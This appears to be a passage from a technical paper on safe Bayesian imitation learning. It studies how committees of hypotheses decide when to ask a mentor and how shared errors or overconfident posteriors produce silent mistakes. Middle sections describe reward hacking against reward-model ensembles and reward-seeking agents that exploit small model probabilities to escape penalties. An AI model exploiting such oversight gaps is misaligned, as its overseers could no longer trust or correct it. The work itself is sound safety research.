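A run in the travel-agent simulation has about 487 questions, over which (1 + ε)ⁿ grows to about 127 at ε = 0.01 and about 1.4 × 10²⁰ at ε = 0.1. With α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, as before, a hypothesis within 1% of the mentor would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of dropping out. For a hypothesis within 10%, the bound is useless after about 200 questions.

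Even 1% is hard to achieve. Each recommendation combined four features, and a 1% error in the probability of each can add up to 4% for the combination. The designer can compensate with a smaller α, but at ε = 0.01 halving α allows only about 70 more questions and multiplies the limit in Theorem 1 by eight.

The safety error can grow with every action, but h loses weight only when the imitator asks the mentor, so the error builds up faster than the loss of weight. About 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation, and over that many steps a 1% error could compound to a factor of 1.01^12,300, or about 10⁵³. A hypothesis within 1% of the mentor would very probably have stayed in the top set for the whole run, but the safety bound would have become useless for almost every event the mentor might cause.

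The limit on questions also weakens, because carrying the leftover ratio through the proof of Theorem 1 replaces 1/w with (1 + ε)ᵗ/w for the first t steps. For the invoice agent with ten equally weighted hypotheses and α at 0.01, the new limit always exceeds the number of invoices unless ε is below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. For larger ε, the imitator might still ask rarely, but that wouldn't follow from this proof.

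For an absolute prohibition, a match within a factor is as strict as an exact match. If m(pay) is 0, then (1 + ε) · m(pay) is also 0, so h must also give paying a probability of 0. The hypothesis must therefore contain the rule about account numbers. It can be slightly wrong only about how often the owner does the things she sometimes does.

Many classes contain no such hypothesis. A neural network that converts its scores into probabilities with softmax gives every action a probability above zero. If the mentor would never take some action, no network of this kind has probabilities within any finite factor of hers.

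### A match within a fixed amount

An additive match requires only that h(a) and m(a) differ by at most ε. If h is in the top set, the safety bound becomes

total probability of a ≤ (1 + θ) · m(a) + ε

For an action that the mentor takes half the time, an ε of 0.01 makes little difference. If she takes it once in a million times, the imitator may take it ten thousand times as often. If she never takes it, the imitator may still take it once in a hundred times.

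Some clients in the travel-agent simulation insist on a Michelin star and quit after the first restaurant without one. The hypothesis class could represent this because a feature's probability could be exactly 1. If the highest available value had been 0.99, the nearest hypothesis would still have predicted the mentor's actual recommendations to within a factor of about 1.01, so it would probably have stayed in the top set. But once the committee had narrowed to that hypothesis, the imitator would have chosen a restaurant without a star about once in every hundred recommendations. The busiest client needs about 8,200 recommendations per run, and a client who insisted on a star and needed that many would almost certainly have quit.

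An additive match can also fail to keep h in the top set. If a client wanted a starred restaurant 99% of the time and the class contained only hypotheses at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the hypothesis at 1 would be within 0.01 of the mentor. The first time the mentor recommended a restaurant without a star, the answer would eliminate that hypothesis, leaving 2/3 as the nearest value.

The same problem arises with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, data from one distribution provides against another. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trusted policy never takes some action, and a model of that policy takes it with probability 0.005. The divergence from the trusted policy to the model is only about 0.005, but the divergence from the model to the trusted policy is infinite, because seeing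 the action once would prove that the trusted policy was not in control. We can rely on a Bayesian imitator to make the first divergence small, but not the second.

That small probability becomes more dangerous when another agent can exploit it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study reward-seeking agents that are penalized for departing from a model of a trusted person's policy. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian model assigns some probability to many actions the person would never take, so the agent can choose those actions for their reward and incur little penalty. Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because that measure is additive. Even with a perfect model of the person, a limit of 0.01 lets the agent put probability 0.01 on something she would never do.

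Allowing an additive error doesn't necessarily make the class smaller either. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes an exponentially large family of mentors in which any two behave completely differently in at least one situation. No hypothesis can be closer than 0.5 in total variation distance to two of these mentors at once, so a class with a hypothesis that close to each mentor needs at least one hypothesis per mentor.

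### A hypothesis that never goes above the mentor

The safety argument requires only i(a) ≤ m(a), which holds if the top set contains a hypothesis h that never gives an action more probability than the mentor does. If h's probabilities add up to 1, as they do in Cohen and colleagues' class, h can meet this condition only by matching the mentor exactly. The condition is therefore weaker than an exact match only if h can leave some probability unassigned. The definition of a policy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* allows this.

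For an invoice with a changed account number, such a hypothesis might put 0.5 on holding and 0 on paying, and leave the other 0.5 unassigned. The owner always holds these invoices, so h is far from her, but while h is in the top set, the imitator never pays one on its own. It asks at least half the time, and when it doesn't ask, it holds. If another hypothesis gives holding a probability of 0.01, the owner's first answer raises the weight of h fiftyfold relative to that hypothesis.

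Unassigned probability is more of a problem on ordinary invoices. If h leaves 5% unassigned everywhere, the imitator asks about at least one invoice in 20 while h is in the top set. Each answer also lowers h's weight by about 5% relative to a hypothesis that matches the owner and leaves nothing unassigned. Either the imitator keeps asking at that rate, or h drops out of the top set and no longer protects the owner.

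The safety inequality can hold even if no single hypothesis is a one-sided match, because the imitator takes the lowest probability for each action separately. Suppose the owner pays with probability 0.6, while the earlier pair of hypotheses put that probability at 0.9 and 0.3. The imitator then pays with probability 0.3 and holds with probability 0.1. Both are below the owner's probabilities, so the inequality holds, but the imitator asks her 60% of the time. Over time, her answers favour the 0.3 hypothesis. Once the 0.9 hypothesis has dropped out, the imitator stops asking and holds 70% of the invoices, whereas she would hold 40%.

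A one-sided match can give both halves of the guarantee only if the committee's predictions also become nearly exact, because an imitator that seldom asks the mentor and keeps its probabilities at or below hers must have probabilities close to hers.

### Later proofs for a mentor outside the class

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the mentor's policy is in the learner's class, and other recent work on imitation also drops the assumption. No published proof appears to settle Cohen and colleagues' conjecture for the top set. The closest result is in Goel, Pei and Wang's *Learning When to Stop* (2026).

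Goel and colleagues study a learner that sees a mentor's actions in one environment but only the situations she encounters in a second. It must act in the second environment and stop before it goes wrong. It follows one policy, checks it against a small committee of others, and stops as soon as any of them disagrees. If the mentor is in the class, the committee comes from the version space. If she isn't, the version space may be empty, so Goel and colleagues let committee members contradict some of her demonstrations but penalize them for it.

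The guarantee depends on Δ, the probability that the best hypothesis departs from the mentor at least once in an episode, in whichever of the two environments makes this more likely. With unlimited data and the best balance between the two requirements, the theorem limits both the chance of stopping in the first environment and the extra cost in the second, measured as a fraction of the maximum cost of an episode, to about 2√Δ. If the best hypothesis departs from the mentor in 1% of episodes, the limit is 21%. A limit of 1% requires it to depart from her in no more than about one episode in 40,000.

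Misspecification also slows learning when data is limited. Halving the part of the limit due to having too few demonstrations takes 32 times as many demonstrations, compared with about four times as many when the mentor is in the class.

The theorem covers only deterministic policies and costs with a known maximum, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey an absolute prohibition. Suppose an invoice with a changed account number appears in 1% of episodes, and no hypothesis depends on account numbers. The agent could pay the fraudster every time and stay within the limit. If an episode can cost at most 100,000 euros, the limit allows an average loss of 21,000 euros per episode.

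In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider hypotheses about the world rather than about the mentor. They bound the risk of an action by finding a plausible hypothesis that predicts a high chance of harm. Their proofs assume that the true hypothesis has some prior weight. They note that if the true hypothesis is not in the class and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

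This remark, like the lower side of a factor match, is about which hypotheses keep their weight. It doesn't extend the limit on harm to this case. The observations might not record whether harm occurred, so the hypothesis that predicts them best may still be badly wrong about harm.

Even if the class contains a good approximation, the learner may be unable to find it. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) cites a proof that, when the mentor is outside the class, finding the member closest to the mentor in Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between probability distributions) is computationally intractable from recorded demonstrations alone. Goel and colleagues prove that a suitable committee exists for a mentor outside the class, but leave open how to compute one efficiently.

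## When every hypothesis is wrong in the same way

A hypothesis close to the mentor can protect her only if the class contains one. If it doesn't, the committee's members may all make the same error, and their agreement then looks the same as it would if the action were right.

### Error and spread

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the earlier identity relating a committee's error to its spread, for a set of neural networks whose predictions they averaged. They arranged its terms like this:

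error of the committee's average = average error of the members − spread

Suppose a committee's three members predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. If the truth is 2, their squared errors average about 9.007, and subtracting the spread of about 0.007 leaves 9, the squared error of the committee's mean prediction. If the truth is 5, the mean prediction is exactly right, but the spread is still about 0.007 because it depends only on the predictions.

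Krogh and Vedelsby saw this as an advantage, because they could estimate the spread from inputs whose true values nobody had measured. The committee's error can't be negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that the members are making large errors, but members that agree closely may be making large errors too. Krogh and Vedelsby add that a strongly biased committee shows little spread, because its networks agree even on inputs outside their training data.

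They used the spread to choose training examples. To train five networks on a square wave, they repeatedly drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the largest spread to the training set. The networks ended up more accurate than with randomly chosen examples. In that setting, a shared error leads only to a missed chance to learn, not to a wrong action.

Adding members helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the average of n members is only as reliable as the average of

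n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call this number the effective size. At ρ = 0.5, ten members are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than two.

### How a true answer can remove the best hypothesis

Suppose an agent sorts inputs numbered 1 to 10 into safe and unsafe, using eleven hypotheses. Under hypothesis k, every input from k upward is unsafe, so all inputs are unsafe under k = 1 and safe under k = 11. The mentor considers 2 and 7 to 10 unsafe, which no hypothesis matches. The best hypothesis is k = 7, which is wrong only about 2.

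If 5 arrives first, the hypotheses disagree and the agent asks. The mentor says "safe", which rules out k = 1 to 5. All the remaining hypotheses classify 2 as safe, so when 2 arrives, the agent wrongly treats it as safe without asking. Later answers leave only k = 7, and the agent repeats this error every time 2 arrives.

If 2 arrives first, the hypotheses also disagree, and the mentor says "unsafe". That rules out every hypothesis from k = 3 upward, including the best member. The remaining two differ only on input 1, and once the mentor calls that safe, only k = 2 remains. Both answers were true, but k = 2 is wrong about 3, 4, 5 and 6. The agent will make those four errors without asking the mentor, whereas the best member would have made one.

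The agent asks about 2 only if 2 arrives before 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the ten inputs arrive once each in random order, this happens one time in five, and the agent makes 1.6 silent errors on average.

The four errors are at least cautious, since the agent treats safe inputs as unsafe. An exception in the other direction makes it treat unsafe inputs as safe. Suppose the owner of the small firm holds every invoice from 400 euros upward except the rent, which is 900 euros. If the rent is the first invoice to arrive, she pays it, and her answer rules out every limit up to 900 euros, leaving only the limit of 1,000. The agent therefore never asks again, and it pays all the invoices between 400 and 1,000 euros that she would have held.

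### Why the version space never becomes empty

In the threshold example, two answers would have refuted the whole class. If 2 is unsafe, k must be 2 or less, and if 5 is safe, k must be 6 or more. But after either answer, the remaining hypotheses agree about the other input, so the agent never asks about it.

When there are only two possible answers, the enumeration algorithm never empties its version space, whatever the hypothesis class and however the mentor answers. It queries her only when each answer matches at least one remaining hypothesis, so her reply can't rule them all out. Even if she tossed a coin for each answer, some hypothesis would fit all of them. A perfect fit to her answers is therefore no evidence that the class is realizable.

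An agent can discover an error shared by all its remaining hypotheses only if the mentor gives an answer that contradicts every one of them. When there are two possible answers, this can happen only on inputs where the hypotheses all agree. An agent that asks only when they disagree never asks about those inputs, so to catch the error it must sometimes ask when they agree.

A committee chosen by posterior weight can't become empty either, because it always includes the heaviest hypothesis. Its members rarely agree exactly, so the imitator occasionally asks about an error they share, but the answers may not correct it. Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses put the probability that the owner pays a certain kind of invoice at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, but she always holds such invoices. The imitator pays with probability 0.90, holds with probability 0.06 and asks with probability 0.04. Each time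 it asks, she holds the invoice, and the hypothesis at 0.90 gains weight because it gave holding the highest probability.

With α at 0.01, the hypothesis at 0.94 drops out of the top set after nine such answers and the one at 0.92 after 21. From then on, the imitator never asks about these invoices. By then it has paid about 740 of them on average, and it goes on paying nine out of ten. All 21 answers were "hold", to which no hypothesis ever assigned a probability above 10%. The posterior weights don't reflect this poor fit because they only compare the hypotheses with one another.

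### Where shared errors come from

The simplest source of shared error is a missing feature, like the account number in the invoice example. If two invoices differ only in that feature, and the owner pays one and holds the other, each hypothesis is wrong about at least one of them.

Members that learn from the same data can also share an error even when the class contains a better hypothesis. If every large invoice in the firm's records came from a new supplier, either the amount or the supplier could explain the owner's caution. If some networks learned one explanation and some learned the other, they would disagree about a large invoice from an old supplier. But if the training method favours one explanation, all the networks may learn it, even if it is wrong.

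A shared architecture matters most on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The data don't constrain the members' predictions there, so those predictions depend on how the architecture extrapolates. The members may therefore all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The mentor's own answers can be biased too. If the owner approves invoices too readily late on Fridays, every hypothesis that predicts her accurately will predict that habit. Copying the habit isn't an error for an imitator, because its guarantee compares it with what she actually does. It is an error if the agent is supposed to do what she would want after careful thought, but a committee that has learned only from her answers has no evidence that would make its members disagree about it.

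### Reward models that differ in their random seeds

Reward models are the closest experimental parallel to a committee of hypotheses about a person. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's outputs, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. If the reward model has errors, the language model tends to learn to produce outputs that score well because of those errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

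Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether a committee of reward models prevents this. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of web text the model learned from. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version to score outputs, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

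On data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On new outputs they diverged, especially if they had different pretraining. In the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different best candidates out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's choices, so they still shared many errors after the second round of training.

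Committees whose members had different pretraining also gave better results. On the Reddit task, with the largest reward models, outputs chosen by these committees beat the original language model's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for committees with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But even the more diverse committees did not prevent five kinds of reward hacking. An assistant trained against them wrote about half its replies as lists, compared with about 8% in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied about twice as much from the post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid false statements. For length and copying, Eisenstein and colleagues found a slight preference in the human data that training had greatly amplified. They found no such preference for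 lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies.

They also tried more cautious ways of combining the scores. One took the lowest score any member gave, much as the imitator takes the lowest probability from its top set. Another lowered the score when the members disagreed. Both made little difference overall, and neither can penalise an output that every member overrates.

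The researchers evaluated most of their results with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the committee. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences, they found more reward hacking. An evaluator can miss a committee's errors if both were trained on the same data.

These models are small by current standards. Training against a reward model is also a harsher test than imitation, because it pushes the language model towards outputs that the committee wrongly scores highly, while an invoice agent handles only the invoices it receives. A fraudster who learned which invoices the agent pays would put the agent under similar pressure.

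Later work has often reduced the computing resources that reward-model committees need by having members share more of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes committees with a single shared network and several small output layers, and others whose members differ only in small add-on adapters. These designs avoid repeated pretraining, but they also lose the diversity that comes from pretraining members separately, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

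### Language models from different companies

Each company chooses its own data and training methods, so models from different companies differ in far more than a random seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on 12,032 harder questions with more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

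Having the same developer explained little of this. It was associated with 2 percentage points more agreement in the smaller group of models and 7 points more in the larger one, where sharing an architecture was associated with another 8 points. In the larger group, pairs with average accuracy but different developers and architectures still agreed about 40% of the time when both were wrong.

Accurate models need a fairer comparison, because they agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA:

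(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. A value of 0 therefore means the models agree no more than independent ones would. CAPA also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not make mistakes much more varied.

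The same study shows why one language model may be a poor check on another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers were correct, without giving the judges the solutions. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). If a developer replaces the human mentor with a language model to save the mentor's time, the model may approve the errors it shares with the committee.

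Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider set of six leading models, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company.

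Other differences between judges also had little effect. Asking for a rating instead of a direct choice did not measurably change the correlation between errors on the main dataset. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second one raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11. Using judges from different model families reduced the correlation on one dataset but not on the other.

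A difference in ability helped much more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five such small models to the six leading ones, the effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. With two possible answers, a judge that is right 66% of the time must disagree with one that is right 92% of the time on at least 26% of questions. An agent that needed both to agree would have to ask its mentor about all of these. Much of the safety that a weak member adds therefore requires asking the mentor more often.

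*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that models from different families do not necessarily make different errors. The errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger judge from Alibaba's Qwen family were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that a Gemma auditor would share fewer errors with a Qwen judge. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one made errors less similar, although the comparison covered only six set-ups.

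Mixing model families can still help in particular cases. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group of models from several families, averaging 72% accuracy, answers a question correctly, while a group made up almost entirely of GPT models, averaging 81%, gets it wrong. In the paper's statistical model, however, adding members eventually stops helping because some questions are hard for all of them.

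Models might share errors because they have already seen some of the test questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested this by removing 154 forecasting questions that might have leaked into the training data. The average correlation between the models' errors rose slightly to 0.78.

### How often the whole committee is wrong

Correlations between pairs of members don't determine how often an agent makes silent errors, because the disagreement trigger fails only when all the members are wrong together. Suppose two committees of three members answer yes-or-no questions of four equally common types. In the first committee, all three members are wrong on the first type, and only one member, a different one each time, is wrong on each of the other types. In the second, all three are right on the first type, and exactly two members, a different pair each time, are wrong on each of the others. In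 both committees, each member is wrong on half the questions and any two members' errors are uncorrelated, but the first committee makes silent errors on a quarter of the questions and the second makes none.

Every member of both committees is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two members are uncorrelated. An agent using either committee would ask its mentor about the three quarters of questions on which the members disagree. On the remaining quarter, where the members are unanimous, the agent would always be wrong with the first committee and always right with the second.

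Chen (2026) proves more generally, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that pairwise correlations can't determine how often models are all wrong at once, and measures that rate directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Because 17 problems is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8.1%. On coding tasks, every model failed on the same 7.9%.

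When Chen posed a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them, a larger share than when they could choose from a list. A model choosing from a list can be right by luck, and one model disagreeing with the others is enough to make an agent ask the mentor.

Hossain and colleagues give a more realistic example of misleading correlations. They changed the reference answers for a fifth of 2,000 pairs, so that most of the ten judges were wrong on nearly all of those pairs. They chose the pairs to fit a bias that some of the judges had towards responses in a particular position. The majority's choices became less reliable, but the panel appeared more independent, because the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

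When every member is wrong, the agent makes a silent error only if they all give the same wrong answer. With more than two possible answers, they may give different wrong ones, and the disagreement still makes the agent ask. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had ten options. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about a quarter, as expected by chance, to all of them. If the questions had only two options, such as paying or holding an invoice, all 160 would have been silent errors.

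*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives enough detail to work out how a disagreement trigger would have performed. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people chose. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right about 290 of them.

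An agent with these nine models as its committee would have acted alone on 319 pairs and asked about the other 681. It would have made 29 silent errors, about one in every eleven decisions it made alone. If the models had erred independently, about one unanimous verdict in 10,000 would have been wrong. On another 22 pairs, all nine models were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so the agent would have asked.

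The trigger would still have been far safer than relying on any single model, since even the best one was wrong on 28.2% of the pairs. Some of the silent errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the errors were skewed toward one label. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of pairs.

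More models of the same kind would not have helped much. The nine models had an effective size of 2.18, and groups of five averaged 1.96. At the average correlation Kohli measured, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent models. The corresponding effective size for human annotators on the same task was 5.8.

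## Overconfident posteriors and the committees drawn from them

Committee members may agree because they share an error, but they may also agree because the posterior has removed every hypothesis that disagreed. An imitator that uses a top set keeps only hypotheses with enough posterior weight, so its safety depends on how the weights behave when no hypothesis matches the mentor. Statisticians have long studied single Bayesian models in which no hypothesis is correct, and these tend to become overconfident. A committee drawn from an overconfident posterior is overconfident too, and this can become permanent because the agent stops asking the mentor when the committee agrees.

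### The hypothesis nearest to the mentor

If the class contains the true hypothesis, enough answers will normally give it nearly all the posterior weight. If it doesn't, the weight normally goes to the nearest hypothesis, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the mentor. For a mentor who takes action a with probability m(a), the divergence to a hypothesis h is

D(m‖h) = sum of m(a) · ln(m(a)/h(a)) over all actions

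The average shortfall of a hypothesis h is the average difference between the logarithm of the true probability of the mentor's action and the logarithm of the probability h gave it. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the mentor's latest action, so the hypothesis with the smallest average shortfall tends to end up with most of the weight.

Suppose the owner pays 60% of invoices of a certain kind, and the class contains only two hypotheses, which put this figure at 80% and 20%. Their divergences from her are about 0.105 and 0.382. The difference is 0.277, so each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by a geometric average of e^0.277, or about 1.32. After 50 answers, the odds are typically about a million to one in favour of a hypothesis that is wrong by 20 percentage points.

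Many Bayesian models have a continuous parameter instead of a short list of hypotheses, and they express uncertainty with a credible set. A 95% credible set is a range of parameter values that together hold 95% of the posterior weight. If the model is correct and has plenty of data, such a set contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, use a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart to explain why this fails under misspecification. With n observations and one parameter, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting value, with variance

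1/(nH)

where H measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. But if someone repeated the experiment many times, the best-fitting value would vary from one data set to the next with variance

I/(nH²)

where I measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood really varies between observations. In a correct model, I equals H and the two variances are the same. In a misspecified model, I can be much larger than H, which makes the credible set too narrow.

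For example, suppose the owner's moods each last for ten invoices, and in each mood she pays either all ten or none. After 1,000 invoices, a model that treats her answers as independent counts 1,000 observations, but there are only 100 independent ones. Its credible set for the share of invoices she pays is too narrow by a factor of √10, so a 95% set contains the true share only about 46% of the time. Longer moods would make this worse. In general, the real coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level, as Wu and Martin (2020) point out in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally not the effect of a misspecified model.

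Committee members drawn from an overconfident posterior would all come from a narrow range of hypotheses and would agree too closely. Widening the range would correct that, but even a credible set with perfect coverage only indicates where the hypothesis nearest the mentor lies. For example, an invoice agent could be properly uncertain about which spending limit best fits the owner, yet every limit in its credible set would still ignore the account number.

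### Two wrong coins

Biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees often get posterior probabilities that seem far too high. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, trace this to comparisons between models that are nearly equally wrong. Bayesian selection tends to support one of these models with high confidence and reject the others, rather than divide the weight between them.

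Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a very simple example. A coin is fair, but the class contains only two hypotheses, which put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. They start with equal weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so

odds = 4^(heads − tails)

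Both hypotheses have the same divergence from the fair coin, so neither fits it better. But after 100 tosses, there is about a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 10. A gap that large puts the odds at a million to one or more in favour of one hypothesis, and only luck determines which.

If the Bayesian model is updated on every toss, its confidence doesn't last. The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails is a random walk, which keeps returning to zero, and each return restores equal odds. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate that the number of returns grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses.

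An imitator may not get that chance. Suppose a mentor tosses a fair coin to decide which of two suppliers gets each order, and the imitator's class contains the same two hypotheses. While both are in the top set, the lowest probability they assign to each supplier is 0.2. The imitator therefore chooses each supplier without asking 20% of the time and asks the mentor the other 60% of the time. Its own choices never exceed the mentor's probabilities, although both hypotheses are wrong. When it asks, she tosses her coin, so each supplier gets an order with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as if she had made every decision herself.

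With α at 10⁻⁶, a hypothesis drops out when the difference between heads and tails reaches 10, because its weight is then 1/(1 + 4¹⁰), just under one in a million. A random walk takes an average of 100 steps to get 10 away from its starting point, so this takes an average of 100 questions, or about 167 orders. If heads are ahead, only the 0.8 hypothesis remains. A committee with one member can't produce disagreement, so the imitator never asks again, and the posterior never changes again because only the mentor's answers change the weights.

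From then on, the imitator sends 80% of orders to one supplier, where the mentor would send 50%. The chance that the next 20 orders all go to that supplier is about one in 87, compared with about one in a million if the mentor were choosing. If she had chosen that supplier 80% of the time, Theorem 2 would have limited the chance of losing the true hypothesis to two in a million. But when she chooses by a fair coin, the imitator is certain to lose one of the two hypotheses that kept it safe.

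Choosing a smaller α only delays this. At 10⁻¹², a hypothesis drops out when the difference reaches 20, which takes 400 questions on average.

The designer could instead keep both hypotheses on the committee whatever their weights. The imitator would then match the mentor's probabilities forever, but it would also keep asking about 60% of orders. More generally, an imitator with a fixed committee never takes an action on its own more often than the mentor would if the mentor's probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities, because the lowest of several numbers can't exceed their weighted average. This covers every mentor between 0.2 and 0.8, but not one at 0.9, who would choose the less favoured supplier 10% of the time, while the imitator would choose it on its own 20% of the time.

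An overconfident posterior can lead to silent errors even when the class contains hypotheses whose disagreement would have protected the mentor. Keeping those hypotheses on the committee restores safety but requires more questions. A shared error also leads to silent errors, but this remedy doesn't work because the class contains no such disagreement.

### What another answer seems to be worth

An agent with a single Bayesian model can decide when to ask without a committee by calculating the value of information. This is the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. The agent asks if this difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

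The agent has to predict the mentor's answer from its own hypotheses, so it gives answer a the probability ξ(a), the weighted average of their predictions. Seeing that answer would multiply the weight of each hypothesis h by h(a)/ξ(a). If the hypotheses all agree on the probability of each answer, then h(a) equals ξ(a) for every h, and no weight changes. By the agent's calculation, no answer would improve its later decisions. If the hypotheses are also certain what the answer will be, it wouldn't improve the present decision either. The value of information is then exactly zero, so the agent won't ask if asking has any downside.

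Both remaining hypotheses assign probability 1 to the owner paying the 200-euro invoice with the changed account number. If a question costs two euros' worth of her time, the agent calculates that asking would waste two euros, when it would actually save 200. The arithmetic is right given the class, under which there is no chance that she would say "hold".

The value of an answer can also shrink while the hypotheses still disagree, because the posterior has become confident. With equal weights on the two coins, the next toss is expected to provide about 0.28 bits of information about which hypothesis is true. Once one of them has only a millionth of the weight, this falls to about a millionth of a bit. Neither hypothesis is true, but the calculation doesn't include any value for learning that.

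Grünwald and van Ommen measure disagreement within the posterior by the mixability gap. The gap is how much worse a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior predicts an outcome, on average, than the weighted average of all the hypotheses does. It is zero exactly when all hypotheses with any weight gave the observed outcome the same probability, even if that probability was only 0.01. Averaging the hypotheses in one model, instead of listing them as a committee, therefore doesn't reveal an error they share.

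### When the nearest hypothesis loses

If a Bayesian model considers only two hypotheses about a coin and one is closer to the truth, its posterior eventually concentrates on that one as it observes more flips. When the class of hypotheses is infinite, the posterior can keep favoring others over the closest one. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem where this happens no matter how much data the learner has.

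The learner predicts a yes-or-no label, and its class contains infinitely many classifiers. One good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples. In one version of the construction, each of the others is wrong on 35%. They are always right on easy examples but do no better than a coin toss on hard ones, which make up 70% of the total. The Bayesian model is misspecified because it assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example.

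Among infinitely many bad classifiers, some will fit the data perfectly by luck. In 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard, so a given bad classifier gets them all right with probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, and one that does can be expected among the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ or so on the list. The proof uses a prior that declines very slowly along the list, which gives this lucky classifier a starting weight of roughly 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The good classifier starts with much more weight, but its 2,000 errors reduce that weight by a factor of about 2⁷²⁰⁰, so the lucky one ends up with more. As more data arrive, the lucky classifier starts making errors and another bad classifier takes its place. Whichever one has the most weight will be wrong on 35% of new examples.

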